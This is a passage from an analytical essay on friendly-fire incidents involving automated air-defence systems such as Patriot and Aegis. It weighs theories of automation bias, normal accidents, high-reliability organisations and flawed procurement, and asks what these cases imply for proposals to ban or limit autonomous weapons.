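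There is less evidence that anyone's attention had lapsed. Riggs describes crews on high alert on the night of the F-18 shootdown, and the RAF board's published findings mention no inattention by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, did see a vigilance problem, describing the job in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley interpreted the panic as the crews' scramble to work out what was happening after hours of passive monitoring, a difficulty that could affect even operators who had watched the display the whole time.

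### Hawley's warning

Hawley thought the fratricides had been likely ever since the Army began relying on automatic mode. Patriot had inherited that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity was much more likely. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that its software was too brittle for automatic use against aircraft. Brittle software performs well in expected conditions but fails sharply outside them. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode.

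The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude. Crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was proud of the results, despite anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly hit friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, and summarised the relevant research in an unpublished paper. By his account, his warnings had no effect. After the 2003 war, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

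That compliment is hard to check. The 2005 version of *The Human Side of Automation* discusses the 2003 war and cites research from after 1992, so it cannot show exactly what the original predicted. Its warnings about misplaced trust, fading attention and loss of skill are also general. Hawley says specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will occur but are very weak at predicting when or how often. Even so, the Army had a warning about the general danger and did not act on it. After 1991 it shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers.

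Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Automation leaves people to supervise, Hawley argues, and they need a detailed understanding of how the software classifies targets and where it fails to recognise an error quickly. Army training before 2003 relied on what an Army board called "rote drills", and a crew that has learned only procedures has no grounds for rejecting the computer's output. Such a crew will approve whatever the system recommends, so the outcome will be the same as if nobody had been there.

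The Tornado case fits this argument. The RAF board described the Patriot crew as "fully trained", but found that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms, so they had not learned the skill they needed that night.

Better training might not solve the problem. Hawley writes that he no longer knows what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be, and that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. If so, the problem is partly the job itself. The officers who spared the second F-18 are some evidence that such supervision can work, though they had more time than most crews would get.

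Bode and Watts, who support a treaty, argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that human control over air-defence systems has already become meaningless in some situations. They think real control over an attack requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado clearly didn't know enough about the situation. They also had little capacity to scrutinise the machine's decision, because they had one minute to act and were used to trusting the system. This standard is much more demanding than a bare requirement for human approval, and the case supports it better.

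### When automatic mode is the better choice

Hawley would keep automatic mode. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who have to approve each shot could be overwhelmed, and the delay could cost lives. He also warns that trusting the system too little can stop it from working as fast as needed during an attack. He criticizes the Army for using a mode suited to one kind of battle in another without thinking hard about the differences.

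The record in Iraq supports part of this. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it defended, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. These missiles were not an especially hard test, because they were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

The reaction to the F-18 shootdown shows how tight human control can weaken a defence. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get permission to fire. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the restriction did no harm. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions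 were still in force.

### What the Army changed

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists improvements including satellite radios that link battalions to higher headquarters, and software to identify and classify aircraft better and to match up tracks. Both address failures that contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley adds that the Army increased oversight of the sequence of decisions leading to a launch and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. Trainees now learn to question the system's classifications. He thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

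The commander who reviewed the RAF board's findings recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the problems behind the fratricides had since been corrected, in the system and in operator training. Hawley disagreed a year later. He reported that courses were not substantially longer, that the Army had mostly added new material to old training programmes, and that it still moved soldiers out of Patriot crews before they became proficient. Hawley had helped to develop some of the ideas the Army had not adopted, which may have biased his judgment. But he cited tests of new Patriot software in which errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when operators met situations they had not trained for.

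## Design-induced error: blaming neither operator nor machine

Design-induced error is a human mistake that a system's design, display or training made likely. It is another explanation for incidents in which the operator or the machine is hard to blame. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado did what the Army had trained them to do, and the Vincennes's sensors gave correct readings.

The idea of design-induced error is older than both shootdowns. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that in 1974 Jerome Lederer, a leading investigator of aviation accidents, objected that a verdict of pilot error did not explain why an accident had happened. He wanted more specific categories, including error "induced by design of aircraft".

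### A test for design-induced error

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Gregson, in *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person*, cites the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, for the point that an error may or may not be negligent, since careful people also make mistakes. A component malfunction is a part's failure to do what its specification required, such as the power supply failure that probably disabled the Tornado's transponder.

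Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually produce. Typically, several faults combine in a way nobody foresaw. A design-induced error can be much simpler, such as pressing the wrong one of two identical buttons.

A useful test is whether a competent, rested and trained crew would often make the same mistake with the same display and procedure. Safety investigators use a similar "substitution test", in which they imagine a comparably qualified colleague in the person's place. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, also compares a person's training and experience with those of peers, and lists "system induced error" separately from possible negligence.

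Whether another crew would have fired at the Tornado can depend on how that crew was trained. Almost any crew with the Army's training would probably have fired, while one that had practised with false alarms might have waited. This suggests that the training and procedures were more at fault than the layout of the display.

On the Vincennes, the IFF indicator probably induced an error, because a busy operator could easily forget to move it by hand. The false report that the aircraft was descending is harder to classify. The consoles gave the altitude as a number, without showing whether it was rising or falling, but other sailors on the ship read out rising altitudes in their radio warnings. Settling the question would require having other crews run the same scenario on the same consoles and counting how many misread the altitude.

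### Normal accidents

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares two established theories of military accidents with one of his own. Perrow set out the older of the two in a 1984 book, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

Perrow was concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways operators cannot easily see or predict. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow thought these features call for opposite kinds of management, because fast-spreading failures require central control, while confusing ones require people on the spot who are free to improvise.

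Scharre uses Three Mile Island to show how this works. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling could not take over because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

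Scharre considers both Patriot fratricides normal accidents. With 60 batteries watching thousands of flights, he argues, even a very rare combination of faults was likely to occur eventually. The F-18 case fits this description well if Hawley's version is right, because the shootdown required a false track, a forgotten automatic mode, an ambiguous order and a missile that found the wrong target. The Tornado case fits less well. Scharre himself says that the IFF failure and the operators' excessive trust were preventable, and the IFF problem had already appeared in training exercises.

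### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers responded to Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their findings. These high-reliability organisations study near misses closely and treat a long run without failures as a reason to look harder for problems. They seek several interpretations of any odd event and keep a small group constantly aware of what the whole system is doing. They also practise improvising and let anyone halt operations.

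If this theory is right, the Army could have prevented the fratricides by running its batteries differently. Hawley writes that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017. He also calls the fratricides normal accidents, so he evidently thinks the theories are compatible. But he warns that becoming highly reliable is hard, partly because it often requires units to develop a culture at odds with the rest of their service.

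Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, which has similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, while the Navy assigned several trained sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them that the equipment could fail. Both services still had lethal accidents, which suggests that teaching people to doubt the machine is not enough to prevent them.

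The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown. Dietterich, citing a later book by Scharre, reports that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the shootdown, so the Vincennes is poor evidence that such practices fail. The manual also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not returned a correct IFF reply, so doubting the machine does not necessarily make a crew slower to fire.

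### Ding's theory: the software came too late to change

Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they focus on how armed forces use a system once they have it. He looks instead at how they buy the software. The US military has typically used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and testing comes near the end. By the time operators try it, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

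According to Ding, this process causes accidents in three ways:

- **It produces confusing controls.** Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect could land on it and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money.
- **It hides problems that depend on how people use the system.** In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software lost accuracy when it ran for a long time. Specialists had written a fix but did not treat it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would go so long without restarting the computer.
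- **It leaves known problems in place.** Operators may report a hazard during final testing, when correcting it would mean reworking the whole design.

Ding tests his theory by process tracing. He works out what each theory implies about who made the important decisions and when, then looks for evidence. The best evidence for his own theory would be a known flaw that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been fixed by more training. He also looks for signs that bad procurement created the complexity or unprepared crews central to the other theories.

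Ding chose three accidents that other writers often attribute to complex software or poor training: the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot fratricides, and the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. He drew on declassified documents and interviewed people who had developed and tested the systems. He says official inquiries tend to avoid the design process because their members are usually operators who do not want to implicate senior procurement officials.

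#### The Vincennes

Ding's main source is Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked in the mid-1970s at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind. He wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it. Without that indicator, operators had to compare readings from different moments and do the arithmetic themselves. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe recommended something close to what Jaffe had wanted.

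Jaffe's managers had some good reasons to refuse. Display space was limited, more data might have overloaded the operators, and the shape of the radar beam could have made the figure unreliable. They also said the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours, and that the Navy's advice came from senior officers who had not operated such systems.

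Jaffe's recollection is plausible evidence that the Navy shut out the people who would use Aegis, but he gave it in 2023, almost fifty years after the dispute. A better display would have helped only if someone had looked at it, and the air-defence officer did not check the altitude already on his console.

A report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, is harder to dismiss as hindsight because its staff finished their interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown. They found that the contractor had tested Aegis on land without firing missiles, and that crews in other trials could guess when and where the threats would appear. But the findings Ding cites concern unrealistic testing, so they were not a prediction that anyone would misread an altitude.

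#### Patriot

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding, drawing on Scharre's book, says the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. This is his strongest evidence, because the same error destroyed the Tornado. But it does not meet his strictest standard, since training on false alarms might also have helped.

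The Army's own inquiry reached a similar conclusion. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Vane asked for a study in 2004 because he was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance". The researchers reviewed 20 years of Patriot's history, and Ding reports that they warned against blaming the operators too much. They pointed instead to faulty early concepts that had become expensive to correct. Hawley took part in that study and is also one of Ding's main sources, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

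Ding adds a third friendly-fire incident, in which a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 Patriot engagements. Including the third makes it three in 12, although Patriot did not fire in that case.

He concedes that the F-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best, because the false tracks were relatively unpredictable. He may be conceding too much. If the reporter Riggs is right, soldiers and a Raytheon employee had seen false tracks in Kuwait before the invasion.

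#### The Kabul airlift

Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its partners flew out more than 120,000 people. The Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which releases early versions and revises them repeatedly in response to users' comments. When the number of flights overloaded the planning tool, Kessel Run's engineers tested and installed fixes within 12 hours, using feedback from the people running the operation.

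This shows that close contact with users can help engineers repair software quickly, but it is weaker evidence about weapons. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission, and that a scheduling mistake might only have forced an aircraft to land in the wrong place. The engineers also had hours to respond, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

#### What four cases can establish

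The cases make it credible that procurement contributed to these accidents, but they cannot show how often it does so or how much it matters compared with training. If most American military software came from a waterfall process, most accidents would involve such software even if the process were harmless. A stronger test would compare accident rates for similar weapons whose software was developed differently. Ding compares the three accidents with one success from the newer approach, but not with any waterfall systems that have good safety records.

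### The same facts, different remedies

The three theories can all account for both shootdowns, but they emphasise different facts and recommend different changes.

| Theory | Vincennes | Patriot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | A changed track number, a stray IFF reply and a gunfight within a few minutes | A false track and an order to ready launchers in automatic mode | Simplify the system and allow more time, or stop using it |
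| High-reliability organisations | Officers relied on spoken reports without checking them | The Army taught drills and trust in the computer | Train for surprises and reward people who raise doubts |
| Ding's procurement theory | The display did not show whether aircraft were climbing | Problems found in testing stayed in the system | Involve operators while the design can still change |

These remedies can conflict. In Hawley's account, the launchers were kept on standby as an extra precaution, but this gave a hurried officer one more thing to misunderstand. Perrow's theory suggests that added safeguards can be dangerous when they make a system harder to understand, while an advocate of high reliability might keep the safeguard and rehearse its use.

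High-reliability organisations give experienced operators some freedom to depart from procedure. Before the McCain collision, the ship's captain routinely ran the steering system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the system's automated functions. Doing so removed built-in protections. Ding concludes that such freedom can increase the danger when the design is confusing.

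Ding's remedy also depends on timing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and proposes certifying military AI systems before the government awards a contract. That would expose some bad choices early, but operators may have little to try out at that stage. Hawley says designers often need trial and error with working prototypes to find out whether people can use a system. Certification before the contract would not replace those trials.

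### The moral crumple zone

Even when many people helped cause an accident, the public often blames the operator. Elish, an anthropologist, calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, an operator who had limited control over the technology absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

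One of her examples is Three Mile Island. Early news reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so operators had to infer it from another reading, which was misleading.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Many headlines still focused on the pilots.

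Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that operators always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and months of inquiry had already identified the fault when the story became public.

Elish does not discuss the Vincennes or Patriot, and her idea fits them only partly. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Fogarty report and none to RCA, and the report's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" protected the technology's reputation. But nobody punished Rogers, and senior officials put most of the blame on Iran. Central Command also cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Elish's idea better fits the F-18 shootdown, after which an Army board recommended a reprimand.

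The USS John S. McCain collision is the best example of design-induced error. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and kept working with Northrop Grumman, the contractor that built the steering system.

### Objections to blaming the design

One objection is that blaming design excuses commanders too easily. Rogers may have pursued gunboats near a busy air route, and no display made him do that. Ding mentions the captain's aggressiveness only in a footnote, as a source of the time pressure on the ship.

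Investigators should apply the test to each decision separately. A good crew might often have left the IFF indicator in the wrong place, but the captain of the USS Sides, who held a comparable job, thought the Vincennes had behaved recklessly. SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto*, a set of principles for European aviation, similarly opposes punishing front-line staff for actions that match their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence. Commanders can also be designers. Army leaders chose the training that taught Patriot crews to trust the computer, so a design explanation makes those leaders more responsible.

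A harder objection is that people can fit a design explanation to any accident afterwards, because they can nearly always imagine a display that would have prevented the mistake. In 2026, after a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in which nobody died, New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated it as a warning about automation. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* argued that a newer system for networking air defences would probably have prevented it. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what caused the error.

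Ding's method is vulnerable to this objection because he also counts evidence that procurement created the conditions the other theories describe. An inexperienced crew or an overcomplicated system can therefore support his theory as well as its rivals. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because a long period without accidents does not disprove that one is inevitable. Advocates of high reliability can likewise say that any organisation that had an accident was not reliable enough. The best protection is evidence from before an accident, such as the tests in which Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles.

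Finding a design flaw does not settle whether to ban a weapon or redesign it. Perrow thought society could accept the risks of the most dangerous systems, shut the systems down, or radically redesign them. Dietterich would not deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. Hawley would keep Patriot's automatic mode despite the fratricides. These choices depend on how much harm an accident could do and what users would lose without the system.

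Perrow's theory is also an awkward basis for a ban on autonomous weapons in particular. Patriot is complex and tightly coupled even when a person has to approve each shot. A simple landmine is neither, though it explodes without anyone's approval.

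## The ban advocates' argument from past accidents

Only some of the ban advocates' reasons for wanting a treaty depend on past accidents. Researchers make the most use of the accidents, and Scharre, one of the researchers most useful to the campaign, does not argue for a ban.

### Who cites the accidents

*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), an early and influential report against "killer robots", called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It made two arguments that do not depend on evidence of accidents: the weapons would lack the human qualities that help to protect civilians, and it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for the harm they caused.

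The group was more lenient towards some weapons that fire by themselves. *Losing Humanity* had a separate category for "automatic weapons defense systems", which detect an incoming munition, such as a rocket, and respond automatically to neutralise it. In a review of American policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) cited Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun as examples. It noted that the Pentagon's lighter rules for supervised defensive weapons were in line with its own position.

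Patriot closely fits this category when it operates in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the 2012 proposal would probably have allowed it. The Patriot fratricides may still be evidence against the weapons the proposal would have banned, but anyone who cites them in support of the proposal needs to explain why.

The appeals before the CCW's review conference in November 2026 were about newer technology. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians exposed to "rapidly advancing military technologies". A programme director at Amnesty International said autonomous weapons were no longer a hypothetical threat, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026). The ICRC's proposals to the CCW also rest mainly on foreseeable problems, such as a weapon's difficulty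 recognising a surrendering soldier.

Some scholars start from incidents. *Humanity's Final Arms Race*, a Common Dreams essay by a human-rights scholar, opens by citing the UN report on Libya for the claim that autonomous weapons "may have killed human beings" for the first time. Most of the essay is about what could happen next, including mass misidentification and an arms race, so its main arguments would hold even if the report were wrong.

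Bode and Watts rely on accidents much more heavily. They examine the Vincennes, the Patriot fratricides and two later airliner shootdowns: Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. They use these cases to argue that human control over air defences has already weakened.

Scharre uses the Patriot fratricides and the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to explain how autonomous weapons could fail. Stop Killer Robots hosts his paper on its website, but he deals only with safety and leaves the legal and moral questions aside. He assumes that autonomous weapons could be lawful in some settings, such as undersea warfare with no civilians nearby.

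### The argument in premises

Put together from these writings, the argument from accidents runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can know in advance every condition in which a complex weapon will attack the wrong target.
2. People supervising the weapon do not reliably catch the mistake before it fires.
3. Greater autonomy removes the last human check, or lets a single fault do more damage.
4. Testing and training can reduce the risk but cannot remove it.
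5. The remaining risk is serious enough that the law should prohibit such weapons or strictly limit them.

The first four claims are about how weapons and people behave, so the incidents can be evidence for or against them. The conclusion also depends on how much risk is acceptable and what armed forces would lose without the weapons.

### Can anyone predict the failures?

Scharre argues that a complex autonomous system may behave safely and predictably in most conditions, but nobody can check its behaviour in all of them, so its operators do not know exactly where the safe conditions end. He therefore rejects the common claim that such systems are simply unpredictable. His example is the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when the computers on eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed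 how crossing it would affect the software.

The loss of the F-18 in 2003 supports this premise fairly well, at least in Hawley's account, in which a false track, a hurried order and an automatic mode combined in a way nobody had planned for. The loss of the Tornado supports it less well, because tests and exercises had already revealed both the misidentification problem and the IFF failures. The Army could have predicted that kind of accident, though not when it would happen.

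The Vincennes shootdown is even weaker evidence that machines are unpredictable, because Aegis measured the airliner's altitude and speed correctly. But it does show that a crew under attack can use a working system in ways its designers did not expect.

The premise also applies less to simple weapons. Scharre thinks the risks of a very simple autonomous weapon may be manageable if people use it only in limited, controlled settings. An argument based on complexity therefore cannot justify banning every autonomous weapon.

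### Do supervisors catch the mistakes?

The loss of the Tornado is good evidence that they sometimes do not, whether the main cause was automation bias or the operators' lack of independent information.

Ban advocates who use the Tornado accident to show that human approval is useless cannot consistently argue that removing it would be a disaster. If human approval achieves a lot, the case for keeping it is strong, but accidents like the Tornado's look less typical.

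An unreliable check can still be worth having. If supervisors stop three of every ten mistaken attacks, removing them raises the number that go ahead from seven to ten, an increase of 43 per cent.

Scharre gives a better answer by distinguishing between preventing a failure and limiting it. An operator may not notice that a weapon is failing until it has hit the wrong target, but can then stop it from firing again. He thinks this happened with Patriot, where people failed to prevent the two fratricides but stopped them from turning into "mass fratricide". Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and he thinks it entirely possible that the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown would have recurred.

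That claim is plausible but hard to test, since nobody ran Patriot without supervisors in Iraq. The best evidence for it is the reported episode on the day after the F-18's loss, when officers saw 15 supposed missiles on their display and held their fire. But people can limit a failure only if they understand it. After the Tornado's loss, commanders put launchers on standby as a precaution, and this contributed to the next death ten days later.

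### Damage potential

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it can do before anyone corrects a failure. He says this depends on the harm from each attack, how quickly the weapon attacks, how long it takes someone to intervene, how much ammunition it has and the area it can reach. He applies the concept to what the Pentagon calls unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to target.

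He compares two weapons that hunt for radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and picks its own target. If both had the same faulty software, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to come across the wrong radar. Each can destroy only one target, but a reusable drone with several missiles could attack repeatedly.

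A made-up example shows how much the type of control matters. Suppose a drone carries four missiles and finds a possible target every ten minutes. A software fault makes it classify a common type of civilian radar as enemy radar, and every target it finds is a civilian radar of this type.

If an operator has to approve each attack, he might wrongly approve the first, see the result and refuse the rest. If he only supervises and needs 25 minutes to realise what is happening and stop the drone, it will have attacked at minutes 10 and 20. With no one able to intervene, it fires all four missiles. Fifty identical drones flying at the same time would share the fault:

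| Type of control | Unintended engagements, one drone | Fifty drones |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each attack | 1 | up to 50 |
| Operator supervises and intervenes after 25 minutes | 2 | up to 100 |
| Nobody can intervene | 4 | up to 200 |

The fleet figures are upper limits. With human approval, the real number could be much lower than 50, because some operators would notice the error and warn the others. Scharre thinks the variety among human operators is an important protection, because thousands of copies of a program may all make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of people are extremely unlikely to do. The human-rights scholar in Common Dreams makes a similar point by comparing human error to posting a letter and algorithmic error to tweeting.

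Different human crews can also fail in the same way. The Army had trained all its Patriot crews to trust the computer, and Central Command concluded that two batteries and their headquarters had made the same mistake about the F-18.

A shared fault also has no effect until something triggers it. The Tornado was in danger because its flight path resembled a missile's and its IFF was not responding. Most aircraft flying past Patriot batteries did not meet both conditions, so the same software could track thousands of flights without a disaster. A fleet would fail all at once only if many weapons encountered the trigger at the same time, for example after a new type of friendly radar arrived or an enemy launched a hacking attack.

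Damage potential also leaves out how often the fault occurs. Suppose the drone that needs human approval malfunctions on 10 of every 5,000 missions, with one unintended engagement each time. An autonomous version that malfunctions half as often but fires four missiles each time causes 20 unintended engagements. If it malfunctions on only two missions, it causes eight, fewer than the drone under human control. Higher damage potential therefore means that autonomous weapons have to fail much less often to be equally safe, and that their worst failures could be far larger than an average suggests, but it does not prove that they would kill more people by mistake overall.

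Scharre worries most about those rare large failures. He argues that a whole fleet of autonomous weapons failing together could be catastrophic, even if each weapon fails less often than one under human control. An autonomous weapon might also start or widen a war, because a drone patrolling during a crisis could attack a target that would be legitimate in wartime but that no commander wanted to hit.

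The Vincennes attack is a reason not to focus only on autonomy, because the harm a weapon does can depend more on what it might hit than on how many times it fires. People approved the attack and the ship fired only two missiles, but 290 people died. The Patriot shootdowns involved more automation and killed three.

### Can testing remove the risk?

Scharre's main argument about testing is that even a low failure rate can produce many fratricides if a weapon encounters friendly aircraft often enough. A policymaker might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide per encounter, but one million encounters would then produce about 100 fratricides. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in the 2003 war.

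Showing that the rate is even that low would take a lot of testing. By a standard statistical rule, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about three million to be as confident that it is below 1 in a million. The trials also have to resemble combat, which is difficult when an enemy is looking for conditions nobody tested.

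Checking the software itself also has limits. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody would know which ones weren't. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers working very slowly.

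Organisations can also misjudge a risk they have studied for years. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers were closer.

All this makes a good case that testing cannot bring the risk to zero, but the Patriot failure had a different cause. Testing and exercises had already found the two faults that mattered most in the Tornado shootdown, and the Army had not fixed them. A ban advocate could argue that this is worse, because more tests will not make an armed force safe if it ignores the results. A defender of Patriot could reply that it is better, because an organisation can learn to act on what it already knows. Scharre's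 example of success is the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, but has never lost one certified under the programme. He doubts that many armed forces could apply such strict standards to every autonomous weapon.

### From risk to law

Even if the first four premises are true, they do not by themselves justify a ban. Every weapon carries some risk of hitting the wrong target, and armed forces accept that risk when they think the weapon is worth it. Scharre concludes that the military need for an autonomous weapon would have to be "quite high" to justify using it, a standard that some autonomous weapons could meet.

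His judgment depends on the type of weapon. Defensive systems that fire automatically under supervision are clearly useful against large salvos of missiles, and at least 30 countries had them when he wrote in 2016. He is far more doubtful about autonomous weapons that target people. Attackers on foot move so slowly that a defender loses very little by waiting for a human to approve each shot. Banning these weapons would therefore give up little military advantage, which supports the ICRC's proposed ban better than any of the accidents do.

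The accidents do little to support rules based only on the type of target. The ICRC would also limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. That rule would not have protected the two aircraft Patriot destroyed, because they were military objects and the operators believed they were missiles. A machine that misidentifies its target can also attack something the rule forbids while classifying it as permitted.

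Limits on an autonomous weapon's operating time, area and ammunition do not depend heavily on correct target identification. A drone with one missile and ten minutes of flight can carry out only one mistaken strike. The damage these weapons could do is therefore a stronger argument for such limits than for a general ban.

### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Bode and Watts think the debate has focused too much on future weapons. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems from around the world, then studied in detail how people and machines had worked together in selected failures. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, so the habits that form around these weapons could spread widely.

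Bode and Watts use the definition of a fully autonomous weapon from Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned for a ban. Once someone has activated such a weapon, it can track, identify and attack targets without further human interaction. They say air defences have seemed unproblematic by comparison because people assume these systems operate under limits strict enough to amount to meaningful human control.

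The British organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Its appeal in diplomacy is partly that governments can support it without agreeing on what it means. Bode and Watts break it into three elements:

- **Technology:** how the weapon works, including whether its behaviour is predictable and whether a person can stop it.
- **Conditions of use:** where, when and against what kinds of target people may use it.
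- **Human-machine interaction:** what the operator knows and can do when the weapon is about to attack.

They consider the last element decisive because it concerns the moment when someone is about to use force. Even a carefully designed weapon with sensible limits can leave its operator with no real choice.

The title of *Meaning-less Human Control* has two meanings. One is that an operator's control lacks substance in some situations, because the system is too fast and complicated for the operator to deliberate about what it is doing. The other is that control has come to mean less over time, as armed forces have handed more and more tasks to machines and moved operators from active control to passive supervision. The paper describes the operator's remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex".

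The Tornado shootdown is strong evidence for the claim about speed and complexity. The Vincennes fits less well because its crew were not acting as passive supervisors. They also had only minutes, but they decided for themselves what the aircraft was, and they got it wrong while the machine displayed the right altitude.

Bode and Watts's claim that control is meaningless "in some situations" is well supported, but their study cannot show how common this is. Their catalogue of what the systems can do doesn't show how well operators understand them in use. They chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases provide little evidence about the many times an operator correctly refused to fire. Showing that control is meaningless in most air-defence systems would require a study of ordinary operations, much of which armed forces keep secret.

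More broadly, Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air defences have quietly changed norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate, by making a reduced human role in targeting seem normal. While diplomats in the CCW discuss what meaningful human control should require, armed forces may be settling the question through practice.

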